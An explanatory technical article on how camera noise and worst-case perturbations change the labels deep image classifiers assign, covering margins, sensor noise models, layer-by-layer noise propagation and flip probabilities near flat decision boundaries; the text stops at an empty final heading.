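# How noise in an image changes the label a deep network assigns

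## What a perception module outputs and what counts as noise in its input

A perception module is a trained neural network that turns sensor data, here a camera image, into a label that the rest of a system acts on. In a car, the label might be "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and the planning software uses it to decide whether to brake or drive on. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network estimates the system's state from a sensor reading and a controller chooses an action based on that estimate. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental system of this kind that guides aircraft along taxiways. The controller uses the estimate, not the image, so a wrong label directly affects the action.

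Because of camera noise, two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken a moment apart, differ a little at most pixels, and occasionally the difference is enough to change the label. How often that happens is a separate problem from how small a change could alter the label if someone chose it carefully. Random noise can rarely change the label of an image even when a much smaller, carefully chosen change would.

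### From pixels to a label

The input to the network is a list of numbers. Each colour photograph in the widely used CIFAR-10 test set, which has ten classes including frogs, ships and dogs, is 32 by 32 pixels and so holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a systematic review of methods for proving that labels do not change, describe the simplest kind of network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector z by a matrix of trained weights W and adds a trained offset b, giving Wz + b. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), to every entry, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class.

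The label is the class with the largest logit. Most modules also report probabilities, which they get from the logits by the softmax formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a photograph of a cat gives the logits 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The softmax probabilities are then about 65% for cat, 26% for dog and 1% for each of the rest. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the label depends on the logits alone.

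What matters for a label change is the gap at the top. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the largest other logit, here 4.1 − 3.2 = 0.9. To follow the margin as noise enters, one fixes the class c that the network gives the clean image and computes

m(x) = z_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of z_j(x)

for the noisy image x. If noise takes half a point off "cat" and adds half a point to "dog", the margin falls to −0.1 and the label changes. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use the same quantity with its sign reversed, and so do later works such as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026). Both count an exact tie as a failure, whereas here the margin has to fall below zero.

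Papers also differ over the reference class, the label with which a perturbed image's label is compared. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) counts a failure when the perturbed image's label differs from the true one. Zhao's guide to the field, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), instead uses the network's own label for the unperturbed image. The flip probability is the probability that noise from a stated distribution changes the label the network gives an image. It follows Zhao's convention, so noise that corrects a mistake counts as a flip.

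A large margin does not by itself mean that the image is far from a label change, because the margin is measured in logits and that distance is measured in pixels. Multiplying the last layer's weights and offsets by ten raises the cat's margin to 9 and its softmax probability to 99.99%, but every image keeps its label and the boundary between cats and dogs does not move. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) compared logit margins with distances to the boundary across networks trained to resist perturbations. In some of them, a small margin was a good sign of a nearby boundary. In a weaker case, the relation varied so much from class to class that the margin was a poor substitute for the distance.

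### Where sensor noise comes from

A camera pixel counts the electrons that light knocks loose during the exposure. The European Machine Vision Association (EMVA, 2021) gives a standard model of the errors in this count, with three sources of noise.

Shot noise comes from the light itself. Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean: a pixel that collects μ electrons on average has a shot-noise variance of μ. No camera design avoids this. Read noise comes from the circuits that convert the charge to a voltage and amplify it. The EMVA model makes it Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ_d that does not depend on the light. Quantisation noise comes from rounding the voltage to a whole number, and rounding has a variance of 1/12 of a squared digital step. Variances of independent sources add, so in units of electrons

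total variance = μ + σ_d² + 1/(12K²),

where K is the gain, the number of digital steps per electron.

This example assumes a sensor with a read noise of 3 electrons and ignores rounding, which would add less than 0.1 to the variance at one step per electron. A well-lit pixel that collects 1,000 electrons has a variance of 1,000 + 9, so its standard deviation is 31.8 electrons, or about 3% of the signal. A pixel in deep shadow that collects 20 electrons has a variance of 20 + 9 and a standard deviation of 5.4 electrons, which is less noise in absolute terms but 27% of the signal. Software that brightens the shadow fifty-fold to match the lit pixel also multiplies the noise by fifty.

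Read noise of three electrons is ordinary. *Characterization of the Teledyne COSMOS Camera* (2025) lists one scientific sensor with 0.5 electrons over a twentieth of its area and 4 over the rest, and *The ORCA-TWIN qCMOS Experiment I* (2025) describes an astronomical sensor with as little as 0.3. Even that sensor would leave the 20-electron pixel with 22% noise, nearly all of it shot noise, so more light helps far more than better electronics.

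Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, darkened 500 well-lit raw images of people step by step, adding the noise a real sensor would produce at each light level, and ran a person detector on the results. Its mean average precision, a score for finding each person and drawing an accurate box, fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10 electrons. Below 3.5 electrons, the detector found nobody. Pais and colleagues did not raise the camera's gain, so some of the loss is due to darkness rather than noise.

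The EMVA model also assumes that the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at every other. This usually holds for raw sensor readings, but the camera's own processing (colour interpolation, denoising, sharpening) breaks it before most networks receive the image. Raw readings can break it too. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) adds a banding term, a random offset shared by all pixels in a row. The paper also notes that the usual assumption of zero-mean noise fails in dim scenes at high gain. The camera subtracts a "black level", its reading in total darkness, and an error in that value shifts the whole image in one direction. Low-light software may then amplify the shift 100 to 200 times.

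Most of the mathematics of label changes uses a simpler model than the Poisson distribution. One option is a Gaussian whose variance increases linearly with the signal. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) uses this model, with the line fitted to 100 shots of a fixed scene. A rougher option gives every pixel independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, the noise level σ. This is convenient, but it makes shadows too noisy relative to highlights, which introduces error into any probability computed under it.

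### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Sensor noise has a distribution, so one can ask how probable a label change is. A worst-case analysis instead checks whether any change in an allowed set alters the label, however unlikely that change would be as noise. This suits cases where an attacker chooses the change. Zhao argues that it is often unnecessary in a benign setting, because a safety case usually needs the risk to be below some threshold, not zero.

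A worst-case analysis usually measures the size of a change δ with the L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, max |δᵢ|. The allowed set is every image within a perturbation size ε of the original in the chosen norm. For an image with only two pixels, this set is a disc under L2 and a square under L∞. On large images, changes with nearly the same L2 norm can have very different L∞ norms. Shifting all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common test size, gives an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L∞ norm of 0.03. Changing just three entries from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of 1.73 and an L∞ norm of 1. A result in one norm therefore provides little information about the other until it is converted.

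Probabilities need a stated distribution, just as worst-case results need a stated norm. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) notes that existing definitions usually confine the random perturbation to a norm ball, the set of changes up to a fixed size. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so very large draws are possible, though improbable. If any region of images has another label, the flip probability is therefore above zero.

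The methods for studying label changes answer three questions:

- How do the outputs spread when the input is noisy? The answer is a mean and a covariance for the logits, such as the covariances that *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs* (2023) computed for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on noisy CIFAR-10 images.
- How probable is a label change? Webb and colleagues write the answer as an integral: the probability density of the noisy image, added up over all images where the label differs.
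- How far can the image move before any label change is possible? Li and colleagues treat this as a minimisation. Find the smallest margin that any image within ε can have, against each other class in turn; if every one of these minima is positive, no perturbation of that size changes the label.

### A network with two pixels

For a real network nobody can compute these answers exactly at reasonable cost. For a small enough one they take a few lines, and the same small network can then test every method. Its image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and its one hidden layer has two units:

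h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The two units are the logits of classes A and B. The image is (1, 0.5), which gives h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0.5. The label is A, the margin h₁ − h₂ is 1, and the softmax probability of A is 73%.

When both units are above zero, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so x₁ cancels out. When only one unit is above zero, the margin still has the same sign as x₂. Both are positive if that unit is h₁ and negative if it is h₂. Both units are zero, and the classes tie, when x₁ is negative and its absolute value is at least that of x₂. Apart from these ties, the label changes exactly when x₂ falls below 0.

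The nearest point on the boundary is (1, 0). Reaching it takes a change of 0.5 to one pixel, so the distance is 0.5 in both the L2 and L∞ norms. The direction of the change also matters. The change (0.3, −0.4) also has L2 length 0.5, but it leads to (1.3, 0.1), where the margin is still 0.2. No change to x₁ alone, of any size, brings the margin below zero.

With independent Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) added to both pixels, the label changes when x₂ falls more than two standard deviations below its mean. This has a probability of 2.28%, or about one noisy image in 44. Roughly one draw in a million falls in the tie region, so whether a tie counts as a change makes no practical difference.

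If both units were always active, the margin would have mean 1 and standard deviation 2σ = 0.5. But in about 8% of draws x₁ − x₂ is negative and the ReLU sets h₂ to zero, which raises the mean of h₂ from 0.5 to 0.513. This lowers the margin's mean to 0.987 and its standard deviation to 0.483. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta, 2018) illustrates the same effect on LeNet, an early network for reading digits, where the average output over noisy copies of an image differs from the output for the clean image.

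A noise level of 0.25 is severe. With a read noise of 3 electrons, it corresponds to a pixel x₁ that collects only about 22 electrons. The darker pixel x₂ would then collect 11, and its standard deviation under the shot-and-read model would be 0.20 instead of 0.25. With Gaussian noise of that size, this modest correction to the noise model lowers the flip probability from 2.3% to about 0.6%, even though the network and the image are unchanged.

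### Estimates and bounds

An estimate should be close to the true value but may be above or below it, while a bound is known to lie on one particular side. If the two-pixel network is run on 1,000 noisy copies of the image, it should label about 23 of them B, though 15 or 30 would not be surprising. If it labels 15 of them B, the estimate is 1.5%, which is not an upper bound on the flip probability because the true value is about 2.3%.

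This mistake appears in published work. Webb and colleagues cite a method that estimated a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a label. The estimate was often higher than an upper bound on the same quantity, so it could not have been a lower bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found the same problem in software that certifies labels. Earlier certifiers often relied on power iteration, which uses repeated multiplication to approximate the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. If it stops early, the result is too small, and the certificate overstates how large a perturbation the label can withstand.

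Attack and verification bound the same distance from opposite sides, as Li and colleagues note. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the label, and if it succeeds, it gives an upper bound. For example, if an attack finds that (1, −0.05) gets the label B, the distance from (1, 0.5) is at most 0.55. A failed attack gives no bound. Verification proves that every image within some radius gets the same label. That radius, called a certified radius, is a lower bound on the distance.

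A method is sound if it never certifies something false. For the two-pixel image, a certified radius of 0.3 is true but loose, while a method that returned 0.6 would be unsound, since (1, −0.05) lies inside that radius. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), when a method simplifies the network, the simplified version may include values that no real input produces, but it must include every value that a real input does produce. Some sound methods use random sampling and have a stated chance of error. Li and colleagues give the example of a method that, with probability 99.9%, does not certify a vulnerable image.

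*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a method complete if it can prove every true statement, so that it raises no false alarms. Given enough time, a complete method settles every case, and if it fails to certify an image, a label-changing perturbation exists. But for ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete, and the known complete methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods that run on large networks are therefore sound but incomplete. When one of these fails to certify an image, the image may lie close to a label change, or the bound may be too loose to show that it does not.

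## How a perturbation grows or shrinks from layer to layer

The method that takes the least compute to estimate a flip probability needs only the network's derivatives at the clean image, without any noisy images. This works because each layer acts on a small enough change to the pixels like a fixed matrix.

### The first-order rule

Take a layer that computes ReLU(Wz + b) and add a small perturbation δ to its input z. The offset b appears in both the clean and the perturbed output, so it cancels from the difference. If no unit switches on or off, the output changes by exactly DWδ, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The product DW is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The next layer multiplies the result by its own Jacobian, and so on up to the logits, which change by Jδ with

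J = J_L ⋯ J₂ J₁.

Suppose δ is random noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which has each pixel's noise variance on its diagonal and the covariances between pixels elsewhere. The covariance of the logits is then the average of (Jδ)(Jδ)ᵀ = J(δδᵀ)Jᵀ. Since J does not vary with the noise, this average is JΣJᵀ.

The label depends only on the margin, so one can skip the full matrix. Let g be the gradient of the margin, which is the gradient of the predicted class's logit minus that of the runner-up. Noise changes the margin by gᵀδ, whose variance is gᵀΣg. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives g in a single backward pass. For Gaussian noise, the flip probability is then about

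Φ(−m / √(gᵀΣg)),

where m is the clean margin and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. This formula considers only one rival class. With ten classes, one can compute it for each of the nine rivals and add the results, which errs on the high side as long as the linear approximation holds.

In the two-pixel network, both units are active at (1, 0.5), so J is the weight matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). At σ = 0.25, the logit covariance JΣJᵀ has 0.125 in both diagonal entries and zero elsewhere, so each logit has a standard deviation of 0.35 and the two are uncorrelated. The margin's gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), so its variance is 2² × 0.0625 = 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.5. The clean margin of 1 is two standard deviations above zero, which gives a flip probability of 2.3%, the same as the exact calculation.

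### A map of the pixels responsible

When the noise at each pixel is independent of the rest, Σ is zero off the diagonal and the margin's variance becomes a plain sum:

gᵀΣg = g₁²σ₁² + g₂²σ₂² + …

Pixel i contributes gᵢ²σᵢ². Plotting these terms as an image shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the two-pixel example, x₂ accounts for all of it.

Such a map differs from a plain gradient map because it also accounts for how noisy each pixel is. The lit and shadowed pixels of the first section had noise variances of 1,009 and 29 squared electrons. If the margin is equally sensitive to both, the lit pixel contributes 35 times as much variance to the margin as the shadowed one. But if the camera brightens the shadow fifty-fold before the image reaches the network, the shadow's noise variance rises by a factor of 2,500, and the shadowed pixel contributes 72 times as much as the lit one.

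When noise is correlated across pixels, the map is incomplete, because the margin's variance also includes terms that link pairs of pixels. Suppose 100 pixels in a row have the same gradient entry g and the same noise level σ. Independent noise gives the margin a variance of 100g²σ². A random offset shared by the whole row, like the banding in dim photographs, gives a variance of (100gσ)², which is 100 times larger. If the gradient entries instead alternate in sign and sum to zero, the shared offset adds no variance.

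Most image networks also rescale their input by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. Dividing by 0.25 quadruples the noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) uses this rescaling to explain why vision transformers trained with CLIP, a method that learns from captioned images, are vulnerable to Gaussian noise. But the division enlarges the image's contrasts by the same factor, so it does harm only if the later layers do not compensate.

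### When noise switches units on or off

The rule is exact only while every ReLU unit stays on or off as it was for the clean image. Raghu, Poole and colleagues proved in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that a ReLU network divides the space of images into convex regions and computes a single linear function within each. The two-pixel network has four regions, separated by the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂. If noise moves an image across one of these lines, the gradient changes.

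The problem does not show up at the image (1, 0.5), because its label depends only on the sign of x₂ on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂. It does show up at (0.6, 0.7), where the margin is 1.3, the second unit is off and the gradient is (1, 1). The rule therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.35 and a flip probability of 0.012%. The true probability is about 0.25%, roughly twenty times higher. As x₂ falls from 0.7, the margin falls at the same rate until the second unit switches on at x₂ = 0.6. Below that point the margin falls twice as fast, but the rule still uses the original slope.

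The chance that a first-layer unit switches depends on the ratio of its clean input to the standard deviation of the noise in that input. For h₂ at (1, 0.5) the ratio is 0.5/0.354, or 1.4, which gives the 8% chance of switching off given in the first section. In a large network some units will switch at almost any noise level, and the error depends on how much those units contribute to the margin. Moment propagation, covered in a later section, corrects for switching by averaging each unit's response over the noise.

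### Growth in untrained networks

In a deep network, J is a product of many matrices, so even a modest gain per layer compounds. This effect is easiest to calculate for random weights. If every layer has k units and each weight is drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_w²/k, the weight matrix multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by σ_w² on average. About half the units are off, so the full layer multiplies the squared length by σ_w²/2. Over 20 layers, a perturbation grows 58-fold in length when σ_w² = 3 and shrinks to about a thousandth of its original length when σ_w² = 1.

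Raghu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They moved an input along a curve and tracked the curve's length from layer to layer. In a random network with large enough weights, the expected length grows exponentially with depth, while the number of units per layer has far less effect. The proof applies from any starting layer, so a perturbation that enters partway through the network grows exponentially with the number of layers that remain.

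Mean-field theory describes the boundary between growth and decay. It treats the values in a very wide random layer as Gaussian, so a few averages are enough to follow the whole network. One of these, χ₁, is the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), the inputs converge when χ₁ is below 1 (order) and separate when it is above 1 (chaos). Signals reach great depth only close to the transition, so very deep networks are trainable only there. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) describes the same boundary using a growth rate λ, which is half the logarithm of χ₁. After L layers, a perturbation's length is proportional to e^(λL). In the paper's networks, which mix two activation functions, λ rises smoothly from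 negative to positive as the share of one function increases.

For ReLU layers without offsets, χ₁ is the σ_w²/2 calculated above, and the layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by the same factor. A perturbation that is 10% of the signal therefore stays at roughly 10%, however large both become, so this growth changes few labels. Chaos has a larger effect in networks with a bounded activation function such as tanh, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. The signal in these networks cannot grow in proportion to the perturbation, so two nearly identical images can end up far apart relative to the signal.

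Raghu and colleagues also added noise to the weights of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Noise of magnitude 0.25 in the first layer's weights cut accuracy by 70 percentage points, while the same noise in the fifth layer's weights cut it by barely 2. This fits a perturbation growing exponentially with the number of layers left to pass through, though noise in the weights is not the same as noise in the image. Training also increased growth. A curve joining two CIFAR-10 images did not lengthen exponentially before training, but it did afterwards, because training had made the weights larger. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard spread, reduced the effect.

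### Attenuation in trained networks

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) found in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* that trained networks can suppress random noise. They wanted to know why networks with far more weights than training images still label new images correctly. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, to 92.45% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images. They then added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, scaled to 10% of that input's length, and measured the error at each later layer relative to the clean signal. This relative error fell rapidly from layer to layer, whichever layer received the noise.

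Any matrix M has a set of perpendicular input directions that it stretches by fixed factors, its singular values. Gaussian noise with the same variance in every entry spreads evenly over these directions. If that variance is 1, the covariance rule gives MMᵀ as the covariance of the output noise. The expected squared length of that noise is then the sum of the squared singular values, which is ‖M‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm. M stretches a signal more than the noise if the signal lies mostly along directions with large singular values.

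Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, with one singular value equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1. If the noise is 10% as long as the signal, its component in each direction is about 1% of the signal's length. The layer stretches the noise to about 14% of the signal's original length. A signal along the strong direction becomes 10 times as long, so the relative noise drops from 10% to 1.4%. A signal along a weak direction keeps its length, so the relative noise rises to 14%.

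Arora and colleagues measure this alignment with the layer cushion. For layer i, with weight matrix A and input vector v, it is the largest number μᵢ for which

μᵢ ‖A‖_F ‖v‖ ≤ ‖Av‖

holds for every training image, so the least favourable image sets its value. From the definition, one can work out what the layer does to evenly spread noise at that image: it divides the relative noise by μᵢ√h, where h is the number of inputs. The layer therefore attenuates noise only if the cushion exceeds 1/√h. A random matrix has a cushion of about 1/√h and leaves the relative noise unchanged, which agrees with the calculation for untrained ReLU networks.

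The two-pixel network is also neutral in this respect. Both singular values of its weight matrix are √2, so the matrix stretches every direction equally. At (1, 0.5) the cushion is 1.58/(2 × 1.12) ≈ 0.71 (exactly 1/√2), and the relative noise is 32% both before and after the matrix. The flip probability is low instead because half of the noise goes into x₁, which does not affect the margin.

Training greatly increased the layer cushion in VGG-19, especially from the eighth layer up, where most of the weights are. To see whether this came from learning real structure, Arora and colleagues trained one copy of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with its real labels and another on the same images with shuffled labels. Both fitted their training labels perfectly, but on held-out images the copy trained on real labels reached 77.22% accuracy and the other 9.86%, about the same as guessing. The copy trained on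 real labels also had larger cushions.

Later layers can amplify noise that an earlier layer suppressed, so a second quantity, the interlayer cushion, covers a stretch of the network. It has the same definition as the first, with the Jacobian J from layer i to layer j in place of A and the signal at layer i in place of v. Under this definition, wide layers automatically have small cushions, since even a stretch of width h that leaves the signal unchanged scores only 1/√h. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the Frobenius norm of J with its largest singular value, which gives that stretch a score of 1 at any width.

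Both cushions assume that the first-order rule holds, and interlayer smoothness measures how far it does. Let M(x + η) be the true output of a stretch of layers when its input x carries noise η, and J(x + η) the output of the linear approximation. The smoothness ρ is the largest number for which, with high probability over the noise,

‖M(x + η) − J(x + η)‖ / ‖M(x)‖ ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖η‖ / ‖x‖.

With ρ = 10 and 10% noise, units switching on or off would move the output away from the linear prediction by at most 1% of the output's length. Arora and colleagues found 1/ρ to be a small constant in VGG-19. However, the noise η in their definition is the error from compressing the weights of earlier layers. They designed the compression to make this error resemble Gaussian noise, but they did not test camera noise.

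An experiment in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2018) connects the cushions to labels. While training ResNet-18 on clean images, the researchers added a penalty that pushed the values in a late layer towards a small number of directions. The penalised networks had larger layer cushions than ordinary trained networks, which had larger cushions than random ones. With strong Gaussian noise in 40% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 57.7% for the ordinary network and 75.1% for the penalised one. With noise in every pixel, the figures were 7.2% and 11.0%, so the larger cushion helped little against the heaviest noise.

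These findings are consistent with the growth that Raghu and colleagues measured after training. Their curve ran from one image to another, and a classifier has to enlarge at least some differences between images to tell the classes apart. They also measured absolute length, while Arora and colleagues measured length relative to the signal. A trained network can stretch a few directions a great deal and still reduce random noise relative to the signal, as the layer with 100 inputs does.

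### Residual connections

Most image networks since 2016 have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. A block that computes x + p(x) has the Jacobian I + J_p, where I is the identity matrix and J_p is the Jacobian of p, so a perturbation δ becomes δ + J_pδ. The residual connection therefore carries the original perturbation forward along with the original signal.

With random weights, p(x) is usually close to perpendicular to x, so the squared length of x + p(x) is approximately the sum of their squared lengths. If p alone multiplies squared length by 0.1, adding the residual connection raises the factor to about 1.1. Over 20 blocks, the squared lengths of both signal and noise would shrink by a factor of 10²⁰ without these connections. With them, both grow about 6.7-fold, so the connections preserve the signal but don't filter out the noise.

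Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, found an average interlayer cushion of 0.20 for one block in a trained 20-layer residual network and 0.00000027 for the matching block in a network without identity connections. They multiplied the cushion by the square root of the input's size, so a block that leaves its input unchanged scores 1. The plain block's low score may come partly from batch normalisation. If the normalisation uses statistics from the current input, doubling the input barely changes the output, and J times the signal is close to zero whatever happens to the noise. Yu and Tomasi also found larger layer cushions in residual networks for all but two layers, but they adapted that measurement to noise in the weights, so it is less relevant to noise in pixels.

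Vision transformers, which are now used for many tasks that convolutional networks used to handle, also rely on residual connections. They cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector, called a token. Attention layers mix information between tokens, and small fully connected networks, or MLPs, process each token separately. In the common design, LayerNorm rescales each token to a standard size before each attention layer or MLP, and a residual connection then adds that layer's output to the original, unscaled token.

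Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, worked out how perturbations grow in this design before training. If q is the mean squared entry of a token, LayerNorm divides the perturbation's squared length by q, so an MLP layer multiplies the perturbation's total squared length by 1 + c/q for some constant c. Each block also adds a roughly constant amount to q, so the factor at block b is close to 1 + ζ/b, where ζ is at most 1, and the product over all blocks grows like b^ζ. With ζ = 0.5, the squared length grows about 11-fold after 128 blocks, compared with about 200,000-fold for a constant factor of 1.1. The signal's squared size grows in proportion to b, so the perturbation does not grow relative to the signal.

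Alekseev checked the theory on an untrained 128-block vision transformer with CIFAR-100 images. In the middle and deep blocks, the measured Jacobian norms were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the predictions. When he replaced LayerNorm with a tanh-like function, growth was much faster, though still slower than exponential.

### Measurements on trained vision transformers

Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, injected noise into a trained transformer, much as Arora and colleagues had with VGG-19. Their main network was DeiT-S, which has 12 layers. At one layer, they added random noise to every patch token, scaled to 10% of the token's length. They did not change the class token, which the network uses to predict the label. They then measured the relative change in the final class token and divided it by 0.1.

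For noise added in the early layers on clean images, the relative change in the final representation was 0.60 times the relative size of the noise, so 10% noise changed the representation by about 6%. The network as a whole therefore attenuates random noise, but only modestly. On severely corrupted images, the ratio rose to between 0.74 and 0.92, depending on the type of corruption. The network is thus more sensitive to further noise on a corrupted image than on a clean one, and a first-order estimate made at the clean image can be too low.

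In DeiT-S, noise added at later layers affected the label less because it had fewer layers through which to reach it, whereas in VGG-19 each extra layer reduced the noise further. The DeiT-S result is probably due in part to how Cha and colleagues added the noise. The class token starts without noise and picks it up from the patches only through attention, so noise added at the last layer cannot reach it.

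*Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) injected noise at every LayerNorm step and separated the noise each step added from the noise it inherited. Inherited noise built up with depth in the patch tokens. In the class token, it stayed smaller than the noise added at the token's own steps. The class token combines many patches that carry partly the same information, and independent errors tend to average out. The mean of 100 independent, equally noisy values has a hundredth of the variance of one value. Errors that patches share do not average out. When the experimenters shuffled the noise between repeated runs so that patches no longer shared errors, the network could combine its patches more accurately.

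Worst-case perturbations behave differently. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compared clean and attacked images inside a vision transformer. In the first three layers, 80% to 100% of the internal vectors had a similarity of at least 0.8 to their clean versions, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors diverged more from the fourth layer to the ninth, most of all in the MLP outputs. The sums that include a residual connection stayed closer to their clean values, even in later layers.

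## Why random noise changes fewer labels than worst-case noise

Close to an image, the boundary between two labels is often nearly flat. For an exactly flat boundary, a short formula gives the probability that random noise changes the label. It also shows why a large random perturbation can be less likely to change the label than a small one aimed at the boundary.

### Noise at a flat boundary

Let r be the L2 distance from the image to a flat boundary, and let u be the vector of length 1 that points straight at it. A perturbation δ changes the label when its component along u, which is uᵀδ, exceeds r. If every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the covariance rule of the previous section gives this component a variance of uᵀ(σ²I)u = σ². The flip probability is therefore

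Φ(−r/σ).

This is the first-order estimate Φ(−m/√(gᵀΣg)) for equal noise in every pixel, since r = m/‖g‖ when the margin is linear. For the two-pixel image, the formula again gives 2.3%.

The length of the noise depends on the number of pixels, although that number does not appear in the formula. The squared length is the sum of the squares of d values, and each square averages σ², so the length is close to σ√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 39. If a flat boundary lies 0.3 away, this noise is about 130 times as long as the shortest path to the boundary, but it changes the label with probability Φ(−3), about once in 740 draws, because almost all of its length runs parallel to the boundary.

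A worst-case perturbation lies entirely along u. If a perturbation of length 0.3 were spread evenly over the image, it would change each value by 0.0008, a fifth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The random noise changes a typical value by about 25 steps. This gap doesn't exist with only two pixels, where noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.35, less than the distance of 0.5 to the boundary.

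If σ and r stay fixed as images get larger, the flip probability does not change. If the noise length t stays fixed instead of σ, then σ is t/√d, and the flip probability Φ(−r√d/t) falls exponentially as d grows. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves a similar exponential decrease when typical images keep some distance from the boundary. In a modified setting without that distance, the flip probability stays above a constant however large d becomes. The flat-boundary formula behaves the same way if r shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

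### Worst-case noise in a random subspace

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that, to change a linear classifier's label, random noise must be larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases in between. They draw m random directions, which span a random m-dimensional subspace, and consider the shortest perturbation in that subspace that changes the label. With m = 1 the perturbation must lie along one random line, and with m = d it is the ordinary worst-case perturbation.

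For a flat boundary, the attacker's best direction is the shadow of u on the subspace, that is, its projection. The squared length of u is 1, and a random subspace captures a share of about m/d of it, so the shadow has length √(m/d). Each unit of movement along the shadow brings the image only √(m/d) closer to the boundary. The distance to a label change within the subspace is therefore about

r√(d/m).

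For affine classifiers, whose logits are linear functions of the pixels plus offsets, the theorem bounds the distance between √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ times r√(d/m) with high probability. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and the accepted chance of failure but not on d, and both √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ approach 1 as m grows. When m = 1, the range is wide because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary. For a single flat boundary, the distance exceeds 1.5r√d along half of all random lines and 16r√d along one in twenty.

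Noise that is almost entirely random can still be dangerous if an attacker controls the small remainder. Fawzi and colleagues point to random subspaces with 1% of the dimensions. Here √(d/m) is 10, so an attacker confined to such a subspace can still change the label at 10 times the worst-case distance r. For a 224 × 224 image and 1,000 classes, their formulas give a distance between 9.2r and 11.0r with a probability of at least 98%. If r is 0.3, a perturbation of length 3 is enough, which is about two brightness steps per value and hard to see.

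The prediction was tested on 1,000 images for each of four trained networks, using an attack to estimate both distances. In subspaces with a hundredth of the image's dimensions, the measured ratio was on average 1.05 times the predicted one for LeNet on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 1.10 times for LeNet on CIFAR-10. It was 1.04 times the predicted ratio for VGG-F and VGG-19, two networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The ratio varied most between images on MNIST, where these subspaces have only about eight dimensions. In another demonstration, the subspace consisted of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. One combination, too faint to see in the image, changed the label to "pineapple".

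### How flat the boundary has to be

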